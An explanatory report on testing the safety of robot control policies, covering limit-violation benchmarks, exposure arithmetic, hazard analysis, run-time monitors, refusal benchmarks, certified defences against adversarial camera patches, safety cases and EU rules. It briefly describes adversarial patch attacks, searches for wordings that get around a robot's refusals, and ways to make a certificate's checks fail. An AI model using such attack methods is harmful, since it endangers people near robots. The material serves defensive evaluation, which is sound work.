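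On the suite that varies spatial relations, the two models again had similar success rates with a moved camera, 69.7% and 68.0%. But successful π0.5 episodes took 22.5% longer than in clean conditions, and the gripper opened and closed 37.8% more. For VLANeXt, the increases were 4.2% and 2.5%. In one successful π0.5 episode, the robot dropped a bowl and picked it up again before putting it on the plate. The drop would matter more if the bowl were full. The success rate does give some indication of such problems, since the rank correlation between lost success and increased jerk was 0.43 across 63 combinations of model, suite and change.

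Jerk is only loosely related to harm. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm by checking ordinary episodes of LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, against eight kinds of limit. A policy breaks a limit if, for example, it causes a contact force above 200 newtons (roughly the weight of 20 kg), moves a bystander object by more than 5 mm or tilts a held object by more than 15°. A limit doesn't apply where the task requires breaking it, as when the robot tilts a bottle to slide it into a wine rack.

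They also score how far the robot exceeded each limit:

$$d = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\max(0,\ \text{peak} - \text{limit})}{\text{severe level} - \text{limit}}\right)$$

For contact force, the severe level is 400 newtons. A peak of 201 newtons scores 0.005, a peak of 300 scores 0.5, and any peak of 400 or more scores 1. An episode's severity is its highest score on any limit.

Fifteen policies each succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO episodes but broke a limit in 18% to 28% of all episodes. Violations were more common in the kitchen tasks. In the table below, the third column is a share of all episodes, and the average severity includes failed episodes.

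| Policy in RoboCasa-365 | Success (%) | Success with a violation (%) | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32.4 | 12.3 | 0.318 |
| π0.5 | 42.3 | 19.8 | 0.195 |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1 | 20.0 | 0.255 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9 | 37.7 | 0.233 |

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded almost twice as often as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, but about 46% of each policy's successes involved a violation. π0 had fewer unsafe successes than π0.5, partly because it had fewer successes overall, but its violations were more severe. Over both benchmarks, 58% of failed episodes broke a limit, compared with 22% of successful ones, so failures were more dangerous on average by these criteria.

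Some violations result more from the task or the limits than from the policy. When the robot had to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every policy broke at least one limit in every successful episode. The forces are also uncertain because the simulator smooths out brief impacts. Fan and colleagues found violations in 4 of 26 successful episodes on a physical arm, where they scored only two of the eight kinds of limit.

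The simulator can affect whether contact changes the success rate. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) measures collisions by agents that follow written directions through a building. In some simulators, an agent that touches a wall slides along it and can still reach its destination. In others, contact stalls the agent, so preventing collisions also raises its success rate.

Testers can measure severity in both kinds of test, by averaging it over changed conditions or by searching for the conditions that make it highest. Developers can also use it in training. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful π0.5 episodes, each with a safe and an unsafe run from the same starting state, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. The share of episodes without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. These scores can't measure harm to people, because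 the simulated scenes contain no people. A force of 100 newtons does far more damage through a knife than through a sponge, so testers also need injury data for the objects the robot will carry.

### How often will the hazard arise?

Consider a kitchen arm that attempts 50 tasks a day. Trials with a dummy show that when somebody's hand is within reach, the arm strikes it in 2% of episodes. The expected number of strikes per day is

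$$N \cdot e \cdot h$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes, $e$ the share in which a hand is within reach and $h$ the probability of a strike when one is. If $e$ is 1%, the arm hits somebody about every 100 days. In a busy household where $e$ is 10%, it does so about every 10 days.

Both kinds of test can measure $h$, but neither can measure $e$, because it depends on the household. The tester chooses the frequencies in a distribution-shift test, and an adversarial search either ignores frequency or takes it from a model built from data.

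Measuring each frequency separately can also give the wrong answer. Suppose half the episodes take place by day and half in the evening. By day, the arm makes a dangerous movement in 1% of episodes and a person is near in 1%. In the evening, the figures are 4% and 10%, because the light is worse and the family is cooking. Multiplying the overall averages, 2.5% and 5.5%, gives a dangerous movement near a person in about 0.14% of episodes. The true figure is about 50% higher, at 0.2%, because the robot does worst when people are most often near. An exposure log therefore has to record the conditions and the presence of people at the same moment.

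The robot itself may also change people's exposure. People who have watched it work for three months without trouble may stand closer or stop paying attention, so a policy that fails less often could end up with more people in its reach. Measuring this effect requires continued monitoring of the robot in use, including near misses. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), in a note on new EU rules, lists post-market monitoring and serious-incident reporting among the duties that requirements for AI in machinery must reflect. Such monitoring begins only after the sale, but a developer can get a first estimate by placing sensors in kitchens before the robot arrives or by running supervised trials.

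### What lies outside the tested factors?

Neither kind of test can show how a policy handles a condition that the test never includes. For example, a robot clearing a table might put a plastic bowl on a hob that was switched off two minutes earlier. The hob looks the same hot or cold, and if it is still hot, the bowl melts. Tests that vary only cameras, lamps, textures and wording would miss this failure, because none of those factors sets the hob's temperature. In the notation used earlier, $x$ has no entry for heat, so a distribution-shift test averages only over kitchens with cold hobs, and an adversarial search cannot find a hot one however long it runs.

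More computing time could improve a weak search, but somebody has to notice a missing factor before a test can cover it. Fan and colleagues name three hazards that their eight limits leave out: people close to the robot, damage from heat, and actual spills. They use the tilt of a held object as a stand-in for spilling, so an overfilled cup carried upright would pass even if it spilled.

The usual remedy is hazard analysis, in which engineers, preferably with people who know the workplace, go through each task and ask what could go wrong and who could get hurt, whether or not a simulator can reproduce it. Accident records help because they contain events the team would not have imagined. A hazard found this way can then become a factor in both kinds of test.

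Some hazards will still be missing from the list, so the robot also needs a way to detect problems while it operates. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, develops monitors that need no examples of failure. One compares consecutive plans, which overlap because the policy plans several actions ahead and replans before completing them. If the plans are inconsistent where they overlap, the policy is behaving erratically. A second monitor uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing.

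A consistency monitor would probably miss a policy that is consistently wrong. OpenVLA and π0 kept reaching for an object's old position after the object had moved, and their consecutive plans may well have agreed. The progress check is more likely to catch that mistake. Neither would detect the hot hob before the bowl began to melt, because the policy is doing what it learned to do. Detecting the heat earlier requires a heat sensor, which someone must have thought to install.

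### Is the task itself safe?

Neither kind of test can show whether a robot should carry out an instruction. Suppose someone tells a robot to pour drain cleaner into an empty lemonade bottle. A robust policy does so even in dim light, with the camera moved or with the instruction reworded. Both kinds of test would score this as a success, although a more robust policy would do the harmful thing more reliably.

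*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) calls this decision safety, which concerns whether an action is appropriate given its meaning and context. It separates this from action safety, which concerns physical limits such as force. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test models with questions about such decisions. The original version, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), included questions generated from hospital injury reports. Two models of that period, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, gave the desired answer to about 90% of the injury questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% on the whole benchmark.

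Google DeepMind released a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, with *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). It covers rare injuries better and adds generated videos and questions about physical constraints. *ARC* (2026), which proposes a system of governance for robots in use, reports that models tested on ASIMOV-2.0 understood risks better in text than in video, and that none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body. It also reports that smaller models that can run on the robot did worse than large ones in the cloud, which is a problem when a robot can't wait for a reply. Google DeepMind added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

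A robot may still carry out an action that one of its models has identified as dangerous, because in many systems one model interprets the request and a separate policy produces the movements. That policy may hardly use the words it receives. OpenVLA-OFT usually reached for the alphabet soup even when it was instructed to get the tomato sauce, and a policy like this shouldn't be expected to refuse a harmful request. A semantic test therefore has to include what the arm does.

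Both kinds of test would then be useful again, with a different definition of success. A tester could count how often the robot refuses or stops when it should, and check whether it still does so when the instruction is reworded, the camera image is poor, or the tester searches for wordings that get around the refusal. The tester would also need to include harmless requests, since otherwise a robot that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Someone still has to decide which requests are harmful, and the scene may not show this. For example, handing someone a peanut butter sandwich is safe unless they have an allergy. *ARC* also points out that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

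### How will people nearby react?

When a robot arm drops a bowl and goes back for it, someone nearby may reach in to help. This puts their hand in the gripper's path and makes them part of the closed loop.

Most of the tests can't show how somebody would respond to a sudden movement, because their scenes contain no people. Majumdar and colleagues had a person stand close to the table as a visual distraction, and the robot's success rate hardly changed. That result concerns the robot's performance on its task, so it doesn't show how somebody would respond either.

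Tests can at least measure how predictable the robot is. Higham and colleagues compared successful episodes with one another and found that moving the camera made their duration, jerk and gripper movement more variable for every model and suite. On the suite that varies spatial relations, the typical spread in π0.5's episode durations more than doubled. Other changes, such as different lighting, sometimes made successful episodes more alike, possibly because untidy attempts now failed.

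Finding out whether a person can live with that much variation requires trials with people, at speeds and forces too low to injure them. The trials have to last for weeks, because a person's reaction on the first day poorly predicts how they act once they trust the robot. They should also include people who don't know how the robot works, such as visitors and children, or suitable stand-ins where the risk is too high.

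### Does the result survive a model update?

When a developer replaces the weights of a robot's policy, earlier test results no longer describe the policy running on the robot, even if the arm, the kitchen and the instruction stay the same. Fan and colleagues tested two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T on the same 800 LIBERO episodes. N1.6 broke a limit in 21.6% of them and the newer N1.7 in 28.0%, while success fell from 97.1% to 94.2%. Both versions had further training for LIBERO, so the new base model may not fully explain the changes. Between π0 and π0.5, success rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, while the violation rate stayed at about 22%.

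An update meant to improve one ability can harm a very different one. In *VLA-Retain*, tuning a policy's visual module usually made the policy worse at following reworded instructions, and a developer who repeated only the camera tests would have missed this. Gao and colleagues validate new weights after training and before release, and they separate release from activating the policy on a robot. This lets a developer try an update on a few supervised robots first.

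When a policy's weights change, the developer can reuse the list of hazards, the test conditions and the recorded failures to test the new version. The old failure rates don't apply to the new version, and the developer needs to run a new adversarial search against it.

### What does a certificate guarantee?

A certificate covers only the changes and the property named in its proof. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a certificate for patches in the camera image. It assumes the adversary can put anything inside one square of at most $P \times P$ pixels, at an unknown location that may change during the episode.

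The method covers parts of the image with masks. The masks overlap so that at least one of them hides any patch of the permitted size. Masks 75 pixels wide and 38 pixels apart, for example, hide every patch up to 38 pixels wide. The system runs the policy with mask $i$ to get an action $A_i$. It then adds each of the other masks in turn and checks how much the action changes. One of these second masks, $j^*$, must hide the patch, so

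$$M_{j^*}\big(M_i(x_{\text{patched}})\big) = M_{j^*}\big(M_i(x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

where $M_i$ is the operation of applying mask $i$ to the image $x$. The policy gives the same action for both sides of this equation, so at least one of the checks compares $A_i$ with an action that the patch can't have influenced. If $A_i$ passes every check, it lies within a set tolerance of that action, whatever the patch looked like. The system certifies an episode if this holds every time the policy chooses new actions.

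With patches in view in simulation, π0.5 succeeded in 90.75% of defended LIBERO episodes and had a certificate for the whole episode in 76.5%. For OpenVLA-OFT, both figures were 94%. On a physical arm, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without a patch, 4 with a patch, and 6 with both a patch and the defence. Three of those six had a certificate. Ten trials are too few to show that the defence helped there, but the proof behind a certificate doesn't depend on the number of trials.

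The certificate guarantees only that the robot acted much as it would have with the patch hidden. If the policy would have knocked over a glass anyway, the certificate covers that movement too. Lu and colleagues can extend the guarantee to task success only by assuming that every episode with sufficiently consistent actions succeeds, an assumption that itself needs testing. The proof also doesn't cover a spotlight that changes the colour of the whole table, a moved camera or a push on the arm.

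The percentages aren't guarantees either. No permitted patch can produce a false certificate, but a patch designed for the purpose might make more of the checks fail, so fewer episodes would be certified. When no action passes, the system continues with the best one it found, without a guarantee. A cautious operator might make the robot stop instead. In the main experiments, Lu and colleagues set the tolerance so that the system could reject up to half of ordinary, patch-free episodes. A looser tolerance would certify more episodes but allow larger deviations. With an 8-by-8 grid of masks, the checks for a single decision could require about 4,000 runs of the policy, although the system ends them early when it can.

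Another approach, taken in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), leaves perception and reasoning to a large model and limits the proof to a small module. The proof identifies the regions of the module's inputs in which it always meets the safety specification, and the developer can concentrate other protection on the remaining regions. The guarantee covers only how the module responds to its inputs. If those inputs place a person two metres away when she is standing next to the robot, a correct response may still hurt her.

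### How do the tests fit into a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated place. Its main claim might be that a robot arm can put dishes away in a care home's kitchen without injuring anyone. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones, finds evidence for each and states what would disprove it.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
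|---|---|---|
| The team knows the important hazards | Hazard analysis, accident records | An incident that fits nothing on the list |
| The policy seldom moves dangerously near a person | Distribution-shift and adversarial tests, physical trials with a dummy | New weights or a changed kitchen |
| Contact at the permitted speed and force doesn't injure | Measurements on the arm | A knife or hot pan in the gripper |
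| The robot stops when something unexpected happens | Tests of the run-time monitor, including its misses | A fault that affects the policy and the monitor together |
| People come within reach as often as assumed | Logs from use | Staff who begin to work beside the arm |

Distribution-shift and adversarial tests provide evidence mainly for the second claim. The failures that a search finds are also useful for testing the monitor.

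Because the other layers also prevent injuries, engineers can accept a higher failure rate in tests of the policy. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous movement in 1 of 1,000 episodes, the monitor misses 10% of these movements, and the force limiter fails 1 time in 10,000. If these failures are independent, an injury occurs about once in 100 million episodes. No feasible number of trials could establish that rate directly, but about 3,000 episodes without a dangerous movement can support the policy's rate of 1 in 1,000, and engineers can test the limiter separately.

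The estimate assumes that the policy and the monitor fail independently. If a greasy lens both misleads the policy and obscures the monitor's view, the monitor can't catch the failures the lens causes, and the estimate becomes ten times worse. A limiter that works from the motors and joints doesn't share the lens, and it reacts faster. In Fan and colleagues' simulations, excessive forces typically lasted one to four control steps, with little gradual build-up. A monitor that waited to see the collision on camera would often react too late, so the arm has to move slowly enough that the first contact is harmless.

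*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a common design in which a capable but unproven controller operates only while monitors confirm that conditions are within a safe region. Outside that region, a simpler, well-understood controller takes over. If an arm is holding a sponge, the simpler controller may only need to stop it. But a humanoid on the stairs would fall if it switched off its motors, and an arm that froze while holding a hot pan over somebody would still endanger them. The fallback therefore needs its own tests, starting from the difficult states in which it will take over.

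### What do the law and the standards require?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, including those caused by contact with people. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses, such as with inputs designed to make a model err. Distribution-shift tests are mostly relevant to the robustness requirement and adversarial tests to the cybersecurity requirement, but the article sets no pass mark for either.

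Article 15 of the AI Act won't apply directly to most robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to the part of the Act where only a few provisions apply. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including Article 15, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The same date applies to high-risk AI in other regulated products that remain under the Act's main rules, while the date for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk is 2 December 2027.

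The new machinery requirements will cover high-risk AI that is a machine or a safety component of one. A component counts as a safety component if it is meant to reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A policy that puts dishes away has no safety purpose, so its status may depend on whether independent limits keep its failures harmless.

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the 2006 directive. It requires manufacturers to assess risks and meet a list of health and safety requirements before they sell a machine. Autonomous machines whose behaviour evolves must stay within their defined task and movement space, and the rules on moving parts also mention psychological stress from interacting with a machine. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organization that follows workplace risks, notes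 that these general requirements apply in full while the AI-specific ones are pending.

The standard ISO 10218:2025 binds a manufacturer only where a law or contract refers to it. One part covers industrial robots and the other covers their installation in a workplace, so household robots need other standards. The standard calls for a risk assessment and for reliable safety functions, such as emergency stops and limits on speed and force. The 2025 edition incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share space with people and added cybersecurity where it affects safety. The standard doesn't prescribe distribution-shift or adversarial tests for learned policies.

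Harmonized European standards could eventually supply such tests, because a product that conforms to one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated that month), they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. They were still developing the rest, including any that would specify how much robustness is appropriate.
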